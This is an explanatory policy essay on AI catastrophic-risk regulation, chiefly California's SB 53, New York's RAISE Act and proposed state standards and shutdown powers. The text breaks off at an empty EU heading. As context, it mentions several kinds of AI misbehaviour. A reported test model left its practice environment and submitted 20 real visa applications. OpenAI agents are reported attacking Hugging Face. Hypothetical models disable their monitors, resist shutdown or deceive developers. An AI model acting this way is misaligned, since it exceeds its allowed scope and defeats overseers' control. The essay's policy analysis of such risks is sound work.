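# Can regulation, norms and researchers' advocacy make AI developers address catastrophic risk?

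## What it means to steer an AI developer

General-purpose AI models are computer systems that write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks across many fields. A few companies, which people in AI policy call developers, train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since about 2023, governments, researchers and some of the companies' own employees have used laws, agreed industry practice and public argument to try to make developers guard against disasters that their models could help cause. To judge whether these efforts work, one needs to know what the disasters are, why a company might neglect them, and what would count as a change in its behaviour.

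### Developers, catastrophes and safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, has the most exact definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. The act places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic is far above that threshold, with revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

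A catastrophic risk, under the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Size alone does not qualify a harm. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
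- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers an unsupervised AI agent that wrecks $2 billion of property in one cyberattack, but not a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere. Some summaries miss that both parts of the definition must be met. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives, which makes the term look much wider than it is.

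Developers use looser terms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind write of "severe harm", and Meta of a "catastrophic outcome". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". "Catastrophic" can therefore describe anything from 51 serious injuries to human extinction, and a measure suited to the smaller harms may do nothing to prevent extinction.

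Developers make most of their own commitments in safety frameworks, published documents in which a company describes how it tests models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most frameworks center on an if-then commitment: if a model shows a specified dangerous capability, the company will either have specified safeguards in place or stop work. OpenAI's framework required adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability and during development for models with "Critical" capability. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development, though some companies have since rewritten theirs.

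### Why a company may spend too little

Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and pollution is the usual example. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments, classed many potential AI harms as externalities.

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm by one percentage point. One per cent of $100 billion is $1 billion, so society as a whole gains five times what the safeguard costs. Now suppose that the company would bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own property. Its gain is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million. It would lose $150 million on the purchase, and if it looks only at its own accounts it skips the safeguard. It breaks even when it bears 20% of the harm. Written out, the company buys when

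s × r × H > C

where s is the company's share of the harm, r the reduction in the chance of it, H its size and C the cost of the safeguard.

The share s can be small because victims have to sue and win, and because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call an injurer without enough assets to compensate its victims "judgment-proof", and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to strong evidence from environmental law that such firms take too little care. It is less clear how far this applies to the largest developers. By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for the invented harm once, and its owners would also lose a business that investors valued at more than $1 trillion. The company still could not pay for a harm of several trillion dollars. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization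 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described the incentive as "privatized profits but socialized harms" and observed that in the worst case there is nobody left to sue.

Three things complicate this calculation. First, some developers have duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Second, safety work can benefit developers financially. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough safety documentation also serves a developer's commercial interests, partly by reducing its legal exposure. Third, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so its concern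 rested on economic principles and evidence from other fields.

### The levers

Two more terms make room for everything that governments, rivals and critics can do. Let F be the penalty for skipping the safeguard and q the chance that the company actually pays it. Let N be what the safeguard earns in customers, recruits and good standing. The company then buys when

s × r × H + q × F + N > C

With q, F and N at zero, the invented company is $150 million short. Each lever works on a different part of the line.

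| Lever | What it is | What it changes | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | A law makes developers publish or report what they know about risks | q and N, because regulators, customers and staff learn who skipped the safeguard; sometimes s, because victims gain evidence | Nothing moves until somebody acts on the information; their reactions must be worth $150 million |
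| Required standard | A law makes the safeguard a condition of training or releasing a model | Removes the option of skipping, so the company weighs C against the whole profit from the model | The company pays the $200 million if the model will earn more than that |
| Penalty | The state fines a company that breaks a rule | F | A $300 million fine with an even chance of payment closes the gap |
| Liability for harm | Courts make the company compensate victims afterwards | s | The share has to rise from 5% to 20% |
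| Industry norm | Developers expect a practice of one another, with no law behind it | N, and the part of C that comes from losing sales to faster rivals | If $120 million of the cost is lost sales and every rival adopts the safeguard, C falls to $80 million and the break-even share to 8% |
| Pressure from researchers and staff | Outsiders find dangers and build cheaper safeguards; employees object, resign or report | The company's estimates of r and H, and also C, N and q | If research shows that the safeguard cuts the chance by four points, a 5% share is worth $200 million and the company breaks even |

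The levers are messier than the table suggests, as liability shows. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model and bargains with firms that build products on it. Making the supplier liable raises safety investment directly, since accidents now cost it money. But liability also cuts everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the accident costs. The supplier may also pass the cost on by charging higher access fees. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that juries have awarded strikingly different sums for similar harms, so a developer can't easily work out how much it might owe. A live test began in November 2026, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents (Jefferson Public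 Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

Compulsory insurance can preserve liability's incentive to reduce risk when a company could not pay for the harm itself. The insurer charges a premium that reflects the risk, so the company makes regular payments to cover a rare, enormous loss. In the example, installing the safeguard would cut a fair premium for full cover by $1 billion, so the company would install it. This requires an insurer able to carry the risk. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, in the National Law Review, quotes Anthropic's doubt that the entire insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

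The effect of a penalty depends on its size and what triggers it. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the maximum under SB 53 as $1 million per violation, where a violation is a breach of the act's own duties, including the duty to follow one's published framework. A single fine of that size would offset less than 1% of a $150 million gap. If it influences a large developer, it must do so mostly in other ways, such as by damaging the developer's reputation or providing evidence for a later lawsuit.

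Staff who press AI developers to change base their case on the same incentives. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A California Assembly committee quoted its complaint that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures do not fix this. The signatories thus doubted the kind of arrangement that Anthropic's prospectus later described.

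American law in late 2026 mixes these levers. *United States*, a survey of the rules by the lawyer Tam, lists a voluntary federal accord, California's disclosure law, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028, and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

### A ladder of evidence

Steering a developer means getting it to do something about catastrophic risk that it would not have done anyway. The evidence for this can be weak or strong, and can be ordered from furthest from the harm itself to closest: changed documents, changed tests and safeguards, changed spending, a delayed or cancelled model, and fewer incidents. Each of these changes is little evidence of steering without a comparison, because developers were already changing fast for their own reasons.

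Documents are the easiest evidence to observe, but also the easiest to misread. The large developers had published safety frameworks in 2026, as SB 53 requires, but the California legislature wrote in the act that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law's effect on documents is therefore whatever it added to the existing texts. Comparing the texts before and after the law is an imperfect measure of that effect, because the European Union issued its code of practice for general-purpose AI in the same period, and it applied to some of the same companies. A developer may also have published early because it expected a law, in which case the "voluntary" starting point already includes some effect of regulation.

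A change in tests or safeguards is better evidence, because it alters what users can do with a model. But a developer that adds a safeguard after a law takes effect may be reacting to a more dangerous model rather than to the law. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, when most risk management was voluntary, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies below the $500 million threshold offer a partial check, because they train models in the same years under lighter duties, though they also differ from the larger companies in many other ways.

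Spending comes closest to the sum above, but growth distorts it. Anthropic's revenue in the three months to June 2026 was nearly fifteen times what it had been a year earlier (up 1,368%). If its safety budget had grown tenfold over that year, the budget's share of revenue would still have fallen by about a third. It is more useful to compare safety spending with what the company would otherwise have spent at its new size.

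A company that delays or cancels a model gives up money, so it is unlikely to do so only for appearances. But models are also delayed by chip shortages or disappointing results, and a company may prefer to call such a delay caution. To judge whether caution was the cause, one would want to know the planned release date, the reason people gave inside the company at the time, and whether the model was otherwise ready to sell.

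Everyone wants fewer incidents, but the number of catastrophes is nearly useless as a short-run measure of progress. Suppose the invented safeguard described earlier cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The odds of ten quiet years are about 82% without it and about 90% with it, so a decade without a catastrophe would be little evidence that the safeguard worked. Smaller events, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, are frequent enough to count. But the count also depends on how many models are in use and who has to report, so a new reporting duty can raise it even while conditions improve.

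There are four views about what moves a developer up this ladder. Some people favour a legal duty to disclose, some favour safety standards that the state sets and enforces, and some favour the developers' own norms. Others argue that competition defeats all three. They disagree about whether developers keep promises that nobody enforces, whether a legal duty changes developers' conduct or only their documents, whether outsiders can check what developers claim, and how far the industry shapes the rules that bind it. They also disagree about how much change researchers and employees have brought about.

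## The case for making developers publish safety plans and report incidents

Supporters of a legal duty to disclose usually call their approach "trust but verify". Developers design their own safeguards and tell the public what they are, and the state checks the claims. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for Governor Gavin Newsom. He had asked for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as an attempt to put the report's recommendations into law, and called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) made the case again in *Trust but Verify*, published in November after most of a year under SB 53. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, was a lead writer of both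 reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on the later report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI.

### Evidence before detailed rules

The people who know most about what a model can do work for the company that trained it. In 2025, outsiders could not learn as much by reading what the companies published. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they disclose. On average, developers scored 47% for disclosing their models' risks, 31% for disclosing what they did about those risks and 15% for disclosing what happened after release. A legislator who wanted to require particular tests and safeguards would have had to guess which ones to choose or copy what the companies were already doing.

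Scams, biased output and privacy violations were well documented by then, but evidence about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was also growing but incomplete, and experts' forecasts of large-scale harm ranged from a few months away to decades. The first *International AI Safety Report* called this an "evidence dilemma": governments may impose useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait. Disclosure is meant to resolve the dilemma by having the state first pass a law mainly to gather information, then write stricter rules once it knows what they should contain.

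Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. In the nine months between Newsom's veto and the final California report, developers made large gains by letting models compute for longer while they answer, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from bigger training runs. A law that identifies dangerous models by training compute alone will miss some of these gains. SB 53 has this weakness because its threshold excludes the computing a model does when someone uses it. The legislature partly addressed this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

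The California report also looks at industries that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Much of the truth came out through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming accurately, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. These cases show how much damage secrecy can do, but they are weaker evidence on whether disclosure laws work, because in neither case did a government order the companies to publish their research early on. Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not assume AI companies share those industries' motives.

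By November 2026 it was harder to justify holding off on stricter rules on the grounds that the dangers were conjecture. Ziosi and colleagues write that risks once thought hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns", since models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They still want the law to produce evidence first, because nobody knows how fast AI will develop.

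### SB 53, duty by duty

The statute has two tiers. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and tell the state about risks from models they use in-house. AGORA's copy of the text shows that the civil penalties apply only to large developers, which short summaries of the law tend to leave out. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under this chapter.

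A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics. Among them are:

- how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, and what safeguards follow;
- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
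- how it manages the risk that a model used in-house will get around human oversight.

The act leaves each company to set its own capability thresholds and choose its own safeguards. The company must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report only has to give the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details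 if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

The act doesn't require a public report on a model that a company uses only internally, because it counts a model as deployed only when third parties can use it. For internal models, a large developer sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. The public therefore learns least about the newest models, which companies may use internally for months before release.

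Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours, and the report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police. The definition is narrower than the word "incident" suggests. It covers four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or bodily injury results;
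- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone will usually fall outside this list. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed this gap. Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that in September Newsom told state officials to convene experts on changes to the law, including a wider definition that would cover such attacks.

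No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it.

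### What New York does differently

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it much closer to California's SB 53. It adopted the same $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident now match SB 53's almost word for word, so it also doesn't cover break-ins that injure nobody.

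| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "Describes how" the developer approaches ten topics | "Describes in detail how" it handles the same ten |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Schedule for in-house risk summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or another schedule the state agrees to |
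| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |
| Power to add reporting duties | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |

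Morrison Foerster calls the required frameworks identical. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds the words "in detail", which give a prosecutor some textual basis for arguing that a vague framework does not comply. No court has yet had the chance to decide how much detail is enough.

The new office may matter more than the law's wording. It can require further reports or publications without another statute, and its budget rises with the cost of its work because the large developers share that cost. The registration rule is less strict than it looks. It bars large developers from building or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not safety, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

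### How publication can bind a company

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release to see whether it can help people make pathogens. The company then falls behind schedule and releases a model without the test. In 2024 this would have broken a voluntary commitment but usually not a law.

SB 53 requires the company to state in its release report how far outside evaluators took part. If it admits that the promised test never happened, the attorney general can sue it for not following its own framework. If it claims that the test took place, the false statement is a separate violation. If it leaves the subject out, the report does not comply. The one lawful way to skip the test is to remove the promise from the framework before the release and publish the reasons within 30 days.

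Published frameworks are meant for customers, investors and employees as well as prosecutors. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers can compare their frameworks, and an investor can ask why a company weakened one. Employees have a clearer basis for complaint, because a company that breaks its own policy now also breaks state law, and the act protects safety staff who report it. Bommasani and colleagues hope that publication and independent checks will produce a "race to the top", in which companies copy the best practice because everyone can see who falls short. They also expect careful developers to face fewer lawsuits, because those developers can show what they did.

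Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents is a fairly small burden for developers. They already produce much of the information for their own use, and publishing facts that rivals already know gives away no competitive advantage.

### Lessons from older regulation

Regulators required companies to plan for their own risks long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, gave this approach its name. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter on a chimney, or set a result, such as a limit on what leaves the chimney. Under management-based regulation, it instead requires the company to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records. American food-safety rules, for example, require meat and seafood processors to work out where contamination could enter their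 production lines and set controls at those points.

Coglianese and Lazer argued that requiring companies to plan suits industries in which companies differ a lot and regulators struggle to measure results. Frontier AI fits that description well. Developers build and sell their models in different ways, and a few years without a catastrophe are poor evidence of good safeguards. But Coglianese and Lazer also cautioned that regulators who know too little to prescribe a technology or a result may also know too little to tell a good plan from a bad one.

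There is some evidence that requiring companies to write plans can work. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear found that factories that 14 US states required to draw up pollution-prevention plans cut their reported toxic releases by more than factories elsewhere in the country.

Her data came from the best-known example of mandatory disclosure, the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that use more than set amounts of listed chemicals must report each year how many pounds they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The law doesn't limit releases, but reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over roughly the next decade.

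James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first data came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. Supporters of SB 53 have a similar mechanism in mind.

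The inventory probably changed what some companies did, but researchers still dispute how much of the fall was due to disclosure. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so some factories would have had to cut emissions anyway. A plant also stops reporting a chemical once it uses less than the threshold amount, which can make any remaining releases look like zero. Bennear (2008) estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from air monitors and found that some of the large reported drops did not appear in the readings.

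The precedent is weaker for AI because safety disclosures are harder to compare. A reporter can quickly rank every factory in a county by pounds of a named chemical. Safety frameworks are written in prose, with thresholds that each company defines for itself, so a reader needs expertise to tell which of two is stricter. Critical safety incidents would be easier to count, but SB 53 exempts individual reports from public-records requests, and the annual summary leaves out the companies' names.

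### A company can write itself a weak plan

If the law punishes a company for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to promise less. A framework with twenty specific commitments gives the attorney general much more to check than one that promises "appropriate measures." SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic, but does not require the approach to be good. The release report must state the extent of outside evaluation, but apparently there could be none. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

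Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge scholars' warning about "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change, and they write that transparency is "often insufficient" without ways to verify it. They recommend public disclosure under clear standards, with a plan for how officials will use the information. SB 53 requires disclosure but leaves most of the standards to the companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present this as flexibility, since companies can fill in the requirements as they establish best practices. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

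The main reply is that disclosure was meant to be only a start. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and want it followed by stronger evaluation, fuller incident reporting and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, took a similar view in February 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that he thought it too early to judge the law and expected that third-party audits, which had been dropped from SB 53, could return under the next governor.

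Further steps came sooner than he predicted. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws creating a framework for independent assessment of AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors. In November his expert group went further and recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). So far, passing a disclosure law has not used up California's political will for stronger measures.

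It is less clear that disclosure under SB 53 prompted these steps. Newsom's September order followed a series of public incidents and singled out the Hugging Face attack, a type of incident that the act's reporting duty does not clearly cover. The Office of Emergency Services can pass individual reports to the governor and legislature at any time, but its first annual summary of incidents was not due until 2027. The governor's experts recommended a stricter law before that summary existed.

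## The case for state-set safety standards and power to stop a model

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can learn that a model is dangerous but has no power to stop it. Suppose a developer tells the office, in a confidential risk summary, that a model it uses in-house has twice switched off the software that monitors it. If the developer has followed its own framework and reported on time, it has complied with the act. The office can inform the governor and the legislature, but it can't order the developer to turn the model off.

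People who favour state-set standards want the government to set the minimum level of safety and want someone outside the company to have the power to stop a model. In *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of supporters' reactions, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says that the companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

Disclosure works only if somebody reacts to it. Investors and neighbours had years to react to factory pollution while the releases went on. A catastrophe that happens in a single incident may leave no time to react, and most of the people it would kill are not the developer's customers and have no reason to read its safety framework. Even if somebody reads the framework and finds it weak, it may be legal, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard.

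Drug regulation shows how a regulator can prevent harm by withholding approval. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more. The company pressed her to approve the drug, but couldn't sell it until she did. In late 1961 doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. A duty to disclose would have done much less, because the evidence about birth defects did not exist when the company applied. Kelsey could withhold approval without that evidence because the company had to show that its drug was safe.

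### California's recommendations

The fullest plan for giving a government this kind of authority over AI is *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California published in November 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it in response to Newsom's September order, with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Several of its ideas come from SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

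The report has no legal force. The legislature had passed none of its recommendations by 1 December 2026, when Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills. He didn't name them, but Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, points to State Senator Josh Becker's bill on the pace of AI development and State Senator Jerry McNerney's plan for safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom would have liked a special session so that new laws could take effect sooner. But the new legislature was not due to take office until 7 December, and the decision to call a session will probably fall to Becerra. In the meantime, Newsom planned an executive order to have agencies prepare for future laws.

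Past bills give some reason to doubt that the plan will survive intact. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had won little support, while those that became law mostly matched what the industry already did.

The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the standards as binding on all AI companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes duties for major developers only, so lawmakers will have to make the scope clear. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, welcomed a recommendation to classify companies that spend heavily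 on AI research as large developers, whatever their revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would then come under the heavier duties, which SB 53's revenue threshold lets it avoid.

A company might promise only "appropriate" precautions against a model helping someone make a pathogen. Under the proposal, the state would set a minimum standard, licensed verification organisations would turn it into tests, and a company whose model failed them would be in breach, even if it had described its precautions candidly.

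Critics worry that such standards will write immature testing methods into law. Nobody has a settled way to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be useless next year. Once a law names a test, companies also have a reason to train their models to pass it. Newsom raised a related objection to SB 1047 in his 2024 veto message, saying that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

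California's experts try to avoid locking test methods into law by having the state set the standard and the verifiers choose the tests, which they can change without a new statute. This makes the rules easier to update but harder to enforce. "The model must not give a novice meaningful help with a pathogen" could last for decades as a standard, but a court would still have to decide how much help is meaningful. A rule that fixes a pass mark on a biology test could be out of date within months, but requirements to guard model weights against theft, report accidents and keep a working off switch depend far less on the science of testing models. A state could impose those now with little risk of choosing the wrong method.

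Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, reports that they would have 24 hours if catastrophe were imminent. They would also have to report more kinds of incident, as Newsom had asked.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an incident that a wider definition might cover. In a test run by Anthropic, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August 2026. Nobody was hurt, the department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. SB 53's list of critical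 incidents does not clearly cover the episode, although an agent that leaves its test environment to finish a task could do real damage with a different task.

The shorter deadline matters most if officials can also stop a model. A 15-day limit may be enough for an office that compiles statistics, but an official who might have to halt an attack needs to know within hours. The federal government also moved toward faster reporting in October, when the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It then put a defence official in charge of designing the reporting process.

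Rules that take effect when a company releases a model can miss the danger of recursive self-improvement, because a company could use one model to build a more capable one without releasing either. The report therefore recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they devote to automated AI research, and that the state have the power to cap such research if it creates a material risk of catastrophe.

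One supporter, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, welcomed this as a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the proposed cap is milder. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the web page of a campaign for faster action, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want a cap at once because they think it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. They disagree with the state's experts about whether there will be a warning. If automated research speeds up over many months, officials who see the computing figures may have time to respond. But if the decisive gains come within weeks, or from better methods that need no extra computing power, the figures could look normal until very late.

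### Emergency shutdown orders

Under the best-known recommendation, which the press calls a "kill switch", developers would do most of the work long before any emergency. Al Bayan reports that each company would draw up a containment plan with its cloud providers for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and cutting off access to a model. Independent technical bodies would test the plan regularly, checking, among other things, that the model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

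If something went wrong, the developer would have to contain it, and the state would step in only if the danger were grave and the developer could not or would not act. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. Their order would take effect at once, although the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident.

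Suppose a company's agents start attacking hospital networks and the company refuses to intervene. If cutting the agents off from the internet would end the attack, officials could order that and leave the company's chatbot running. If the agents had found a way around the restriction, officials could order the company to shut down the whole model.

Officials could also stop a safe model. Drug regulation has had this problem. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that after Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, the flow of new medicines fell by more than half and patients lost more than they gained. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. With AI, some also fear that politicians will use safety powers to punish companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave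 such a warning about a federal order that only asks for voluntary access to new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

Federal officials have already stopped models, and did so without the safeguards that California's experts propose. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer of 2026, while officials were reviewing new models without published criteria or defined timelines. She accepts that governments should review dangerous models, but wants them to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, limit how long it can take and answer for the result. California's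 proposal meets these demands fairly well because it has a stated standard of evidence, a judge and a rule for ending the order. But "compelling evidence" is a matter of judgment, and a developer could not check in advance whether its model met that standard the way an exporter can check a chip's processing speed.

Suppose a two-week halt of a model would cost a company and its customers $1 billion, and a disaster would cost $100 billion. The halt is worth ordering if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the disaster. Officials who wait for compelling evidence that a disaster is imminent will therefore pass up many worthwhile halts. The proposed rule leans towards leaving models running, which should reassure critics who fear that regulators will halt them too readily. But nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, which would not justify the halt. Court review helps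 mainly by forcing officials to give reasons that someone else can examine.

A shutdown order also comes too late once thieves have copied a model's weights or the developer has published them for anyone to download, because the developer cannot shut down the copies. Al Bayan notes that the California report acknowledges this difficulty. The same difficulty makes this kind of law hard to apply to open models. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that critics feared SB 1047 would "squash" the open-source AI community, whose members share models freely.

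The companies that build the most capable models mostly run them on their own or rented servers, where a shutdown order can still work. If a model could leak, the state has to act earlier by requiring strong protection for the weights. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the state has to refuse permission before publication. The objection is right that a shutdown power can't be the only safeguard, and this strengthens the case for standards that apply before release.

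### The European Union's binding rules

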